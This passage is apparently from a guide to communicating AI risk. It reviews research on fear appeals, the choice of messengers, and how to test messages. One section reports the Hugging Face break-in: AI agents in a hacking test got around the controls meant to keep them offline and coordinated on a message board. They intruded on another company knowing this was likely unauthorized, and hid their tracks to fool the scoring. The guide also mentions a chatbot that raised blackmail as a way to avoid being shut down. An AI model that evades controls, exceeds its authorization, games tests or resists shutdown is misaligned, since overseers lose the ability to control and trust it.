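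Few of the experiments concerned dangers of this kind, and only 13 of Tannenbaum and colleagues' 248 samples were about the environment or society. Their average effect was 0.24, close to the overall figure, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02, which is almost nothing, to 0.45. More than half of the 248 samples consisted of university students, who may be easier to persuade than the general public.

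Health research is a better guide to AI risks that people can reduce on their own. If a caller who sounds like her grandson asks for money, a grandmother can hang up and call him on the number she already has. Like wearing a seat belt, this is a precaution she can take herself, without waiting for a new law.

Climate change is a closer comparison for risks that people can only reduce together. Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole (2009) found in Britain that frightening images drew people's attention to climate change but also made them feel they could do little about it. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer (2011) gave students an article about global warming that ended with either terrible consequences or possible solutions. Students who strongly believed that the world is fair became more skeptical of global warming after reading the frightening ending, but not after reading the one with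 solutions.

A much larger experiment by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) compared 11 messages and exercises among 59,440 people in 63 countries. A text full of bad news about the climate increased people's willingness to share information by about 12%, more than any other message or exercise. But it reduced the effort they put into a dull task that paid for trees to be planted. Posting a warning takes seconds, so a frightening message may spread widely without leading people to do much work.

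Hopeful messages can make people less motivated to act. Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding (2016) found that people who read an optimistic message about progress on carbon emissions were less motivated to cut emissions than people who read a pessimistic one, partly because the danger seemed smaller to them. People who hear that AI companies are working hard on safety could likewise decide to leave the problem to those companies.

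Climate change differs from AI because people can do something small about it every day, such as taking the train, and because scientists agree on its cause. Even so, the climate studies are a reason to doubt that either fear or hope works best for every purpose.

### Do people reject talk of extinction because they avoid thoughts of death?

Trippenbach and colleagues give this as the first of three psychological reasons why warnings about extinction fail to mobilize people. They suggest that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with" such warnings. They draw their evidence from terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s.

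According to the theory, people know that they will die and need protection from the terror this could cause. When something reminds them of death, they first push the thought away, for example by telling themselves that they are healthy. Once they are no longer consciously thinking about death, they defend whatever makes their life feel meaningful, such as their country, their religion or their self-esteem.

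In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others write about something else, such as watching television. After a short break, American participants might read one essay that praises the United States and one that criticizes it. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will more strongly prefer the person who wrote the patriotic essay. Brian Burke and colleagues (2010) pooled 277 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.35, which is large for social psychology.

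Such a high average can mislead if researchers mainly publish experiments that find an effect. In Many Labs 4, Richard Klein and colleagues (2022) repeated the essay experiment with 1,550 participants in 17 laboratories and found no effect, even in laboratories that used a procedure the theory's proponents had helped design. Armand Chatard and colleagues objected that some laboratories had tested fewer people than planned. They reported an effect when they analyzed only the larger samples that had used the proponents' procedure. Bjørn Sætrevik and Hallgeir Sjåstad also failed to find the effect in two experiments in Norway. The effect may exist under some conditions, but it is clearly less dependable than the 277 experiments made it seem.

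Even if the essay effect were reliable, it would not show that people avoid warnings about extinction. The experiments test what people defend after a reminder of death, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues' claim is mainly about pushing the thought away. The many successful experiments therefore give that claim little support, and the failed replications don't refute it.

Fear appeals provide a more direct test, because 89 of the samples in a meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues came from studies whose messages mentioned death. They tested three predictions from terror management theory and concluded that none had support. But they used a strict rule, counting two averages as different only if their margins of error did not overlap. When researchers measured the outcome on the same day, messages that mentioned death still had a positive average effect (0.16), but it was smaller than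 that of other messages (0.34). The margins barely overlap, and this difference would probably be significant under a standard test. It fits the idea that people resist reminders of death at first, but the messages also differed in subject, since warnings about dangerous driving mention death more often than warnings about tooth decay.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge an awkward case: *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion although it was about mass death. They explain that the danger felt real to people in 1983 because they remembered the Second World War and knew pictures of Hiroshima. If they are right, the difficulty with AI is that people can't picture the danger, and a concrete explanation could help.

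People who come to hear about extinction do not seem to dismiss it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the talk and a discussion that included counterarguments, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it.

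The people most likely to avoid the subject would not have come to an event with "everyone dies" in its title. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because the talk upset them. Soares both gave the talk and helped write the study. The study did not measure fear or whether people took action. Its results show only that some people can listen to an hour-long talk about extinction and take the argument seriously.

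The claim about death is therefore too weak to justify leaving extinction out of a talk. Messages about extinction ranked last when campaigners compared themes, but that may be because people find extinction implausible, or less urgent than paying the rent, rather than because they are afraid to think about it. If people don't believe extinction could happen, a gentler tone won't help much, and the speaker needs to explain how it could.

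### Hope and efficacy in messages about AI

No published experiment seems to have given people the same warning about AI with and without an effective response. In the closest one, by Battiston and colleagues, a pessimistic statement about jobs did not clearly change people's willingness to sign a petition. The statement promised that an invented politician would protect people, but it did not tell readers what their own signatures could achieve.

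*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments that deal more directly with hope. Some participants read that scientists agree about AI that serves the public good. The message made people think more scientists agreed, and this went along with more favorable beliefs about AI and greater hope, support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness. The effects varied with people's "collective scientific efficacy", roughly their belief in what scientists can achieve together.

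Belief in a group's abilities may therefore affect how people react to news about AI, even if they can do nothing themselves. But the researchers measured support for beneficial AI, not concern about its risks. A message that makes people hopeful about medical AI could leave them no better informed about loss of control. The effects on support were also indirect. The researchers controlled who read the message but not who became hopeful, so something else about the hopeful readers could explain their greater support.

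A warning about extinction from AI can't honestly appeal to expert agreement, because experts disagree about the risk. Even when scientists do agree, as they do on the cause of climate change, telling people so mostly corrects their beliefs about what scientists think and does little to make them worry or support action.

Hopeful messages about AI can also change which policies people want. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, reading about AI's environmental benefits increased support for government subsidies to adopt AI. A company selling AI would welcome that effect, but a speaker who only wanted to calm her audience might change their views on public spending without noticing.

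### Fear without helplessness

Advice to "avoid fear" can mean leaving out anything frightening, or describing the danger plainly while making sure that people don't leave feeling helpless. The research on fear appeals gives some support to the second approach, but no reason to take the first.

Some fear is a reasonable response to what many experts believe. If a speaker thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction but explains this so soothingly that nobody is worried, she leaves her audience with a misperception of the risk. A speaker who thinks the chance is one in a million has no good reason to frighten anyone about it.

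Avoiding the subject doesn't prevent fear either. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) asked 330 Americans about their fears and hopes for AI. They mentioned job losses 144 times, uncontrollable AI 49 times, and better services such as medicine 74 times. A speaker who mentions only benefits such as better medicine doesn't address the fears many listeners already have.

Reassurance can also fail to tell people what they want to know. After the Chernobyl accident, European governments told the public that their own reactors were safe. This message was about the threat, but in a French poll that Witte quotes, most people living near two nuclear power stations wanted information about efficacy. Forty percent wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public in an accident, and 43% wanted information about preventing accidents and about the effects of radioactivity. Only 11% wanted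 information about the risk of an accident.

False reassurance probably also reduces trust, as it did among the English sheep farmers after Chernobyl. People who hear that AI is under control and then read about a break-in by AI agents may react the same way. This evidence comes from case studies, so it can't measure how much trust a speaker loses by leaving out a frightening fact. The risk is greatest when listeners are likely to find out the fact later, as they usually can with AI.

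Fear still harms the people who feel it. A child who can't sleep after a school talk on extinction gains nothing from being afraid, and neither does an anxious adult who already checks the news every hour. For them, it makes sense to keep the frightening part short, leave out vivid details and spend more time on what people are doing about the danger. Legislators should hear the full account, because they can change the rules.

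Most of the experiments also measured persuasion, so a fear appeal counted as a success if more people did what it recommended, even if they then greatly overestimated the danger. Someone who wants people to have an accurate view needs to check their beliefs afterwards as well as their actions.

### What to include

Someone explaining a frightening risk should give a probability or a range, describe what people are already doing about the danger, and offer the listener something to do. Without a probability, listeners have to guess how likely the danger is from the speaker's tone. "AI could kill everyone" could mean a chance of one in two or one in a million, and a frightened tone will suggest the higher figure.

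A speaker who gives a probability should also say where it comes from, what outcome it covers and what conditions it assumes. The 5% median from Katja Grace's survey covers both human extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The average answer was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher numbers. A speaker can say, "Half of the researchers said 5% or less, but some said far more." The audience at Harvard answered almost the same question, but on the assumption that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. A speaker who left out that assumption would be presenting a forecast about a world with little regulation as a forecast about what will actually happen.

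Speakers who describe what people are doing about a risk should also say what is still missing, since good news alone may make listeners complacent. A speaker who mentions developers' safeguards against biological weapons, for example, should add that having a safeguard doesn't prove that it works.

What listeners can do depends on the risk.

| | A scam with a cloned voice | Loss of human control |
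|---|---|---|
| How likely | A local figure from the police or a bank, if there is one; otherwise "this happens, but I don't know how often" | The range of expert estimates, with the outcome and conditions |
| What people are doing | Banks may delay or question unusual payments | Developers and researchers test models for dangerous behavior, but can't yet guarantee that they will find it |
| What a listener can do | Hang up and call the relative on a known number | Comment on a particular proposal, or join a group that is working on one |
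| How much that helps | It stops most such scams if the person really does call back | One comment rarely decides anything; many together sometimes do |

Asking people to do one specific thing is probably better than asking for a new habit. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis, fear appeals had about twice the effect when they recommended a one-time action (0.43) as when they recommended a repeated one (0.21). The two kinds of message may also have differed in other ways, but a specific request like "send a comment by Friday" is still easier to remember than "stay engaged".

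The speaker should not exaggerate what the action will achieve. If she says that a petition will keep AI under control and nothing changes, people have less reason to believe her next time. If she has checked that it is true, she can say, "This won't settle it, but the committee reads these comments, and so far it has mostly heard from companies." Some listeners will still do nothing. They may be in denial, or they may understand the risk but have more pressing concerns, such as caring for a sick parent.

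## Choosing the examples and the speaker

A speaker who warns about losing control of AI is asking people to worry about something that has not happened yet. The speaker can point to well-informed people who are worried, or describe something AI systems have already done. The research firm Engagious tried both approaches in the summer of 2026.

### Two rounds of dial tests

In a dial test, people listen to a speech or watch a video and turn a dial, or move a slider on a screen, to show how they feel about each moment. Software records the settings continuously and averages them for each group, so researchers can see, for example, at which sentence conservative men's ratings fell. A moderator usually then asks participants what they were thinking when the ratings were highest and lowest.

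Engagious ran its tests with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on July 28 and 29 and again on August 13 and 20. The first script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For the second round, the firm replaced the three men with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible to them, and Engagious reports "a sizable persuasive effect". It recommends telling the story in this order:

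1. Current problems, such as jobs, data centers, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. The Hugging Face break-in, as a sign of what is emerging.
3. Future catastrophes, whether people cause them with AI or AI causes them by itself.
4. Specific government rules.

The script proposed six policies: government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents, a "kill switch", tighter export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centers. In the first round, people supported all six whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so someone who only wants support for such rules may not need the third step. Conservatives also preferred specific rules to the general idea of "more regulation".

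A poll from before the break-in suggests the same. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, but only 56% were more concerned than excited about AI. So at least 30% wanted the switch without being more concerned than excited. This is only a rough check, because someone can be excited about AI and still fear a catastrophe. The sample also came from opt-in panels, and respondents could agree to an off switch without giving anything up.

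The improvement between the two rounds of dial tests is weaker evidence than it looks. Engagious does not say how many people took part. Focus groups rarely have more than a dozen members, so if there was one group of each kind, each round had about 48 people at most. The tests also had no control group that heard a script with neither argument.

The script also changed in other ways. The first version said that AI makes people dumber, which users didn't believe about themselves. The second said that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. The second script also admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have won over some skeptics by itself. That admission may also be why participants started naming films such as *The Terminator*.

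Engagious wanted a message that would win support for safety rules. It also tested an optimistic script for the other side and found its arguments weak, but an AI company might have written a better script.

A persuasive example can still give people an inaccurate view. The break-in is good evidence that AI agents can get around controls and do things their developers never intended, but much weaker evidence that AI could kill everyone. A speaker who moves from the first claim to the second needs to explain how one could lead to the other, or listeners may think the break-in proved that AI could kill everyone.

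### When a company leader gives the warning

Most Americans distrust the people whose warnings the first script relied on. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 45% of US adults said they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, another 29% had "not so much", and only 3% had a lot. The poll didn't measure how people react when these leaders warn about their own products, but such warnings could plausibly backfire.

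Some listeners will take an AI company's warning for advertising, since a product that could end the world must be very powerful. Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times* compares AI companies to the makers of Listerine, who in the 1920s gave bad breath a frightening medical name and raised their sales from $115,000 to more than $8 million in seven years. Others will suspect that a large company wants rules its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump accuse AI safety campaigners of promoting regulation that would favor Anthropic.

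A third reaction is to ask why the leaders are building AI at all. *AI's PR is in the toilet for good reason*, a column in the conservative outlet The Blaze, compares their estimates of the risk of catastrophe to Russian roulette in which "the people loading the cylinder are asking to be trusted". The leaders' warnings may be even less likely to persuade conservatives since September, when Trump rejected the industry's calls for a slowdown and, according to *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026), blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject.

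People can believe someone they distrust if he seems to be arguing against his own interests. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams showed in 1966 that even a convicted criminal could be persuasive when he called for tougher courts. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes experiments in which people were more open to opposing views from an AI than from a human. Perceived motives may explain this too, since people apparently didn't think the AI was trying to persuade them.

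A chief executive's warning sounds like an argument against his own interests to a listener who thinks a slowdown would cost him money, but like a sales pitch to one who thinks he wants to impress investors. This could be why the same three names worked fairly well with liberals and badly with conservatives, though the dial tests can't show whether it is.

A company's admission that something went wrong is usually better evidence than its leader's prediction, because other people can check it. Some people will still be suspicious. After OpenAI took responsibility for the break-in at Hugging Face, a skeptic quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called it "basically a marketing pitch". Platformer called this ridiculous, since OpenAI had lost control of its models and the police were involved. An expert quoted in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked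 into HuggingFace* gave more useful advice, which was to separate the technical evidence from the marketing. A speaker can mention that Hugging Face reported the intrusion before anyone knew OpenAI was behind it.

### Experiments that vary the speaker

In a 1951 experiment, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students the same articles but credited them to different sources. Some students were told that an article on atomic submarines came from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The trusted sources changed more minds at first, but the difference had disappeared after about four weeks.

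The difference in trust between those two sources was very large. When people trust both speakers about equally, who is speaking seems to matter little. In their experiment on AI and the environment, Brodeur and colleagues told some participants that the information came from a scientist and others that it came from the news. The negative text lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 28 points when attributed to a scientist and by 30 when attributed to the news. The positive text raised it by 20 or 21 points. Of the many outcomes, the speaker clearly affected only one, how much people wanted a refrigerator with AI, and that may well have been chance. Brodeur and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2019 study by Hafner and colleagues, in which people's choice of heating depended on the content of the message but not on which of four kinds of messenger delivered it.

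These results don't mean that every speaker would be equally persuasive. Neither a scientist nor a journalist has much to gain from a story about AI's electricity use, but the head of an AI company has something at stake. It would be more useful to test the same warning from all three. Zhang (2026) ran a similar experiment in China in April for *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, with 635 adults and mock social media posts from six sources, including scientists, the government, AI companies and science influencers. The published description covers the design but not the results, and Chinese attitudes to these sources may differ from American ones.

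American polls that compare quotations are harder to interpret. *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, from the Institute for Family Studies, reports that voters agreed more with statements by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by the AI investor Marc Andreessen. But the three men had said different things, so voters may simply have preferred what the pope said. The institute's *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 38% of voters agreed with a hopeful statement by Altman about scientific progress and only 18% disagreed, so people evidently don't reject everything a company leader says.

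Research on other subjects suggests two kinds of speaker worth trying. Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs (2018) found that corrections of false beliefs about climate change worked best when they came from Republicans, who were speaking against their party's usual position. Marcella Alsan and Sarah Eichmeyer (2024) studied messages about flu vaccines for men without a college education, and found that ordinary people were better than medical experts at making them want the vaccine, especially the most reluctant men. A warehouse worker might likewise persuade his colleagues more easily than a professor would, at least about AI and jobs, though they may reasonably question what he knows about loss of control.

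Few people seem to be training doctors, religious leaders and other trusted non-experts to talk about AI. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a forum post by a climate communicator, found no organization that does for AI what the charity Climate Outreach does for climate change in Britain, which is to train such speakers.

In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, the sources US adults trusted for guidance on AI safety included AI researchers at universities and nonprofits, international bodies and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody. Scientists are also not a safe choice of speaker for every audience. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general. The University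 of Wisconsin–Madison found that trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind differs by party, even though AI isn't a polarized issue.

If an audience has already named the people it would believe, those names are a better guide to choosing a speaker than any national ranking. If none of those people is available, the speaker can at least say who pays her and what she would gain if the audience agreed with her.

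### Paying creators to carry the message

Since 2025, several groups that warn about AI have worked with people who already have an audience on YouTube or TikTok. The videos on the British nonprofit ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a single paid collaboration with a creator got 1.6 million. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of *SciShow*, a science channel run by the author Hank Green, and the episode got 1.8 million views.

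Other groups pay for creators' work rather than for a single video. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supports creators for eight weeks and requires 60% of their posts to be about AI's effects on society, which can include jobs as well as catastrophe. Janet Oganah, a fellow, posts on TikTok mostly about AI and work. About 70% of her audience are women, many of them from the African diaspora, and she says they might not otherwise hear from the AI safety movement.

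These figures count how many times people started a video, not how many people watched to the end, believed what they heard or remembered it a week later. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a quarter of the 1.6 million viewers reached the part about AI risk and 2% of those changed their minds. That would be 8,000 people, a good result for one video. But if the viewers already agreed with the video or found it silly, it could have had the same view count and changed no one's mind.

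Chasing views can also distort the message. The Philadelphia Inquirer gives the example of Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety. He made a video about a chatbot that, in an Anthropic test, raised blackmail as a way to stay switched on. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper. It then got 10 million views. The detail was real, but most people who scrolled past the title never learned that it came from an experiment.

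Viewers need to know about the payment because they usually trust a creator to be independent. Martin Eisend and colleagues (2020) combined studies of sponsored content and found that disclosure helps people recognize the content as advertising and makes them trust the source somewhat less. A campaign therefore has a reason to keep the label small. But the industry's allies already talk about a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and viewers who discover a hidden payment will have good reason to doubt the whole video, including the true parts.

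A "sponsored" label may not tell viewers enough, because they will probably assume that a popular presenter believes in the danger he explains. Green told the newspaper that he leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes other views seriously and wants his viewers to hear a variety of them. A creator should say who paid, whether the sponsor could change the script, and what he thinks. A creator on a fellowship with a quota should mention the quota too, even if nobody paid for that video. The same applies to creators who take money from AI companies.

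### Telling a real incident fairly

A fair account of an incident explains what happened, what did not happen, how typical it was and what people still dispute. The Hugging Face break-in is a good test case because it was serious and easy to exaggerate.

The basic facts come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, shared tips on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained some private data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 700 agents took part and that OpenAI found out a week later.

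An early version of a story may get the motive wrong. Many news outlets reported that the agents were looking for the answers to their test. The outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents already had a way to produce answers and were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could make their answers look legitimate. These findings came out on August 26, six days after Engagious's last dial test, so any script from that summer still in use is worth checking.

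Explaining what did not happen is just as important, because listeners fill the gaps with what they have seen in films. No human told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI had told them to hack. Their instructions were to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", according to Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

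It is harder to say how typical the break-in was. Hendrix lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as companies whose agents intruded on outside systems in 2026, and Reboot Democracy adds that agents running on Google's Gemini got into three companies during tests. The break-in was clearly not an isolated event, but nobody has published the number of tests that ended without trouble, so a speaker can't give a rate.

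The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI let some agents work on a problem for far longer than its products allow, and its models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed on the message board. The break-in is therefore better evidence of what agents may do when they are stuck on a very hard task than of what a chatbot will do when asked for a recipe.

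Experts disagree most about whose failure it was. Reboot Democracy blames a series of bad human decisions and objects to words like "rogue". It points out that someone had left login details on the public internet and that OpenAI had switched off safeguards that would have caught the intrusion. In The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, a researcher says "the front door was left open" on some other accounts the agents reached. But one of the outside investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

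Both sides can be right about the facts. OpenAI's security was poor, and its agents did things nobody had asked them to do. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized, then went ahead anyway. Better security might have stopped them, but poor security does not explain why they tried. Some questions are still open, partly because OpenAI had not published the exact prompt it gave the agents and had asked the outside investigators to look at only one week of activity. Researchers told Scientific American that outsiders could not fully assess the failure without more information.

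A speaker can cover all this in about a minute:

"In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, without some of the usual safeguards. Some of the test problems may have been impossible to solve. Hundreds of agents got onto the internet, where they weren't supposed to be, and broke into another company, Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack it, and OpenAI took about a week to find out. The agents got some private data, but OpenAI says its own customers' data was safe. Other AI companies have had similar incidents, though we don't know how many tests go smoothly. Some experts blame careless security, and others see a warning about AI itself. The incident shows that a company can lose track of what its agents are doing, though it doesn't prove that AI could wipe us out."

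The next version is shorter and more exciting:

"This summer an AI woke up and escaped from its lab. Seven hundred machines chose a leader, declared war on another company and covered their tracks. Nobody could stop them. Next time it will be your bank."

It isn't much wilder than some real headlines. Cluley (2026), in *OpenAI's AI "goes rogue" and hacks Hugging Face*, quotes one that reads "Humanity is no longer in control of its most awesome creation". Several of its claims also have some basis in fact, which makes them harder to correct.

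| Claim | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| An AI woke up | The break-in is not evidence that the agents were conscious |
| It escaped from its lab | The agents did reach other companies' computers, but listeners will picture something that is still at large |
| Seven hundred machines | The number is about right, but the agents were programs, mostly copies of the same one or two models |
| They chose a leader | One agent often coordinated the others, but there is no sign that they elected it |
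| They declared war | They mainly wanted to find out how their test was scored |
| They covered their tracks | They did, mostly to fool the scoring system |
| Nobody could stop them | Hugging Face contained the attack, and OpenAI began shutting down the tests once it noticed |
| Next time it will be your bank | This is a forecast that sounds like a fact |

A speaker can mislead just as badly by understating the danger. The summary "A company left a door open, and a program did what it was told" would reassure almost anyone, but it leaves out that the agents also found previously unknown security flaws and that attacking Hugging Face was never part of their task.

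## Testing whether the message worked

A fair account of an incident can still leave listeners with the wrong idea, and applause won't show the speaker whether it has. People are also poor judges of which messages work on them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* reports that people told researchers gentle, polite climate messages would motivate them, but in a trial on 350,000 people, urgent messages that told them what to do worked better. Best-worst scaling relies on what people say about messages, so it can't catch this kind of mistake.

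Asking people how much a message has changed them is not much better. In a pilot study by Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, 100 Americans read one of four short texts about catastrophic AI risk and said how it had affected their concern. Of these, 79% said they were more concerned, but there was no comparison group who hadn't read a warning. The question also invited people to report a change, and 20 of the 100 were Wilson's friends and family, so some may have reported one out of politeness.

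### The procedure

A fair test has four steps:

1. Choose the main outcome and write it down before anyone sees the message.
2. Decide at random who gets the message.
3. Give everyone else a control message of similar length and format about something unrelated.
4. Ask both groups the same questions straight afterwards, and again some weeks later.

A test of a message can measure knowledge, estimated probability, worry, support for a policy, or action. The choice matters because a message can change one of these and not another. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles on AI risk. The frightening article raised people's ratings of the risk more than the hopeful or mixed one did, but all three raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no clear difference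 between them.

Opinions are also a poor guide to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade British adults to sign real petitions, while a control group talked to an AI about something neutral. Across 15 versions of the persuasive conversation, the ones that increased support for a petition the most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In a second experiment, giving people information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16 percentage points. The conversations mostly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the petition, while the signatures they gained came mostly from people who already supported it.

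A test can measure several outcomes, but only the one chosen in advance should decide whether the message worked. Suppose a leaflet has no effect, and a researcher checks five unrelated outcomes, each with the usual 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance that at least one will look like a success is 23%.

Random assignment is easy with leaflets, because the organizer can shuffle two kinds together before handing them out. Giving one leaflet to the morning class and the other to the afternoon class doesn't work nearly as well, because the classes may have different teachers, and the test could not separate the leaflet's effect from the teacher's.

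The control message shows how much people's answers would have changed anyway. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested whether talking to an AI makes people doubt a conspiracy theory they believe. The control group talked to the AI about firefighters, American medical care, or cats and dogs. The study needed this group because it included only people who rated their belief at 50 or more out of 100. People whose answers vary are more likely to get into such a study on a day when their answer is high, and they will then tend to give a lower one the next time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Similarly, if a speaker invites only people who seem unworried about AI, some of them will give a more worried answer the second time whatever he tells them.

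### What went wrong in the AI Impacts survey

Grace and Young (2024), in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, describe four polls they ran for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. They call the project "small and scrappy", but it is more instructive than many tidier studies because they report openly which results confused them.

About 570 Americans took part, 500 of them in the main poll. They first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. Then they read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. Ten were real arguments, which *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) sets out with counterarguments. One is that people will build very capable AI agents but fail to give them goals compatible with human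 welfare, and that these agents will end up controlling the future.

In the first poll, participants also saw the counterarguments. Of the 40 people who did, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. Many of those who lowered it had called the argument fairly compelling. If people were equally likely to move in either direction, a split this uneven would happen about once in 80 times, so it probably wasn't luck.

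Grace and Young suspected that the counterarguments were responsible and removed them from later polls. In the main poll, 20% of people then raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Their explanation is plausible, but they compared separate polls. A proper test would have randomly assigned who saw the counterarguments within a single poll. The rise in the main poll is also uncertain, because only about 100 people raised their estimate while 75 lowered it, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time.

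Researchers can easily overlook people who see AI as less risky after receiving a message. Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, describes a study by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such risks. The study showed 500 Americans and Dutch people one of ten articles or videos, and their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The study had no control group. To count how many people the item had affected, the researchers treated any increase as a success and any decrease as no effect. By that rule, Grace and Young's main poll would have had a success rate of 20%, and the 15% who moved in the opposite direction would have been counted as unaffected.

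The eleventh argument was a control. Grace and Young introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It was the third most compelling of the eleven. It did worse at raising estimates, coming third from last. Some people may have rated it highly because they agreed that AI will make music, without thinking this dangerous. Either way, a rating of "compelling" does not show that someone has accepted the conclusion. One participant gave an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut her estimate from 26% to 0%. (The sex is a guess.)

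The way people entered their answers also affected their estimates. Some typed a number, some moved a slider, and some clicked a button for a range such as 5–25%. People who clicked buttons gave much lower estimates from the start, perhaps because two of the buttons, "under 1%" and "1–5%", made low answers seem normal. People who used sliders changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice.

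With buttons, the researcher also has to turn each range into a number, and the choice of number matters when the whole effect is 1.3 points. Grace and Young used something like the geometric mean, which is about 11% for the 5–25% button, while the midpoint is 15%. Someone who moved up to that button from the 1–5% button would therefore have risen by about 9 points on their method and by 12 points using midpoints.

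The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates, although campaigners use it often. One reader suggested this was because the argument gave 5% as an example of the chance that experts see of human extinction, while participants' own estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. Most participants therefore learned that experts were less worried than they were, and some sensibly lowered their estimates. That is a failure only if the aim was to raise estimates.

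### How many people a test needs

To find out whether an argument really raises estimates by 1.3 points, a researcher would need far more people than Grace and Young had. The usual formula for comparing the averages of two equal groups is:

people in each group = 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The standard deviation measures how widely the answers are spread. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 comes from wanting 80% power, which means that four out of five such tests would detect the difference if it is real.

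The table uses assumed standard deviations of 25 points for people's estimates and 10 points for the changes between their first and second estimates. Neither figure comes from the polls.

| Difference to detect | People per group, comparing estimates | People per group, comparing changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 points | about 5,800 | about 930 |
| 3 points | about 1,090 | about 175 |
| 5 points | about 390 | about 63 |
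| 10 points | about 98 | about 16 |

Comparing changes in people's answers requires fewer participants because someone who starts at 2% and someone who starts at 60% may still move by similar amounts. But assuming that these changes have a standard deviation of 10 points is optimistic, since it requires a correlation of 0.92 between people's first and second answers. If the correlation were 0.7, detecting a 1.3-point difference between groups would require about 3,500 people in each group.

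In the main AI Impacts poll, each argument had only about 45 readers. Even with the optimistic assumption, the average change for each argument would have a margin of error of about 3 points, more than twice the average effect. So the ranking of the arguments, including expert opinion's last place, may be mostly luck.

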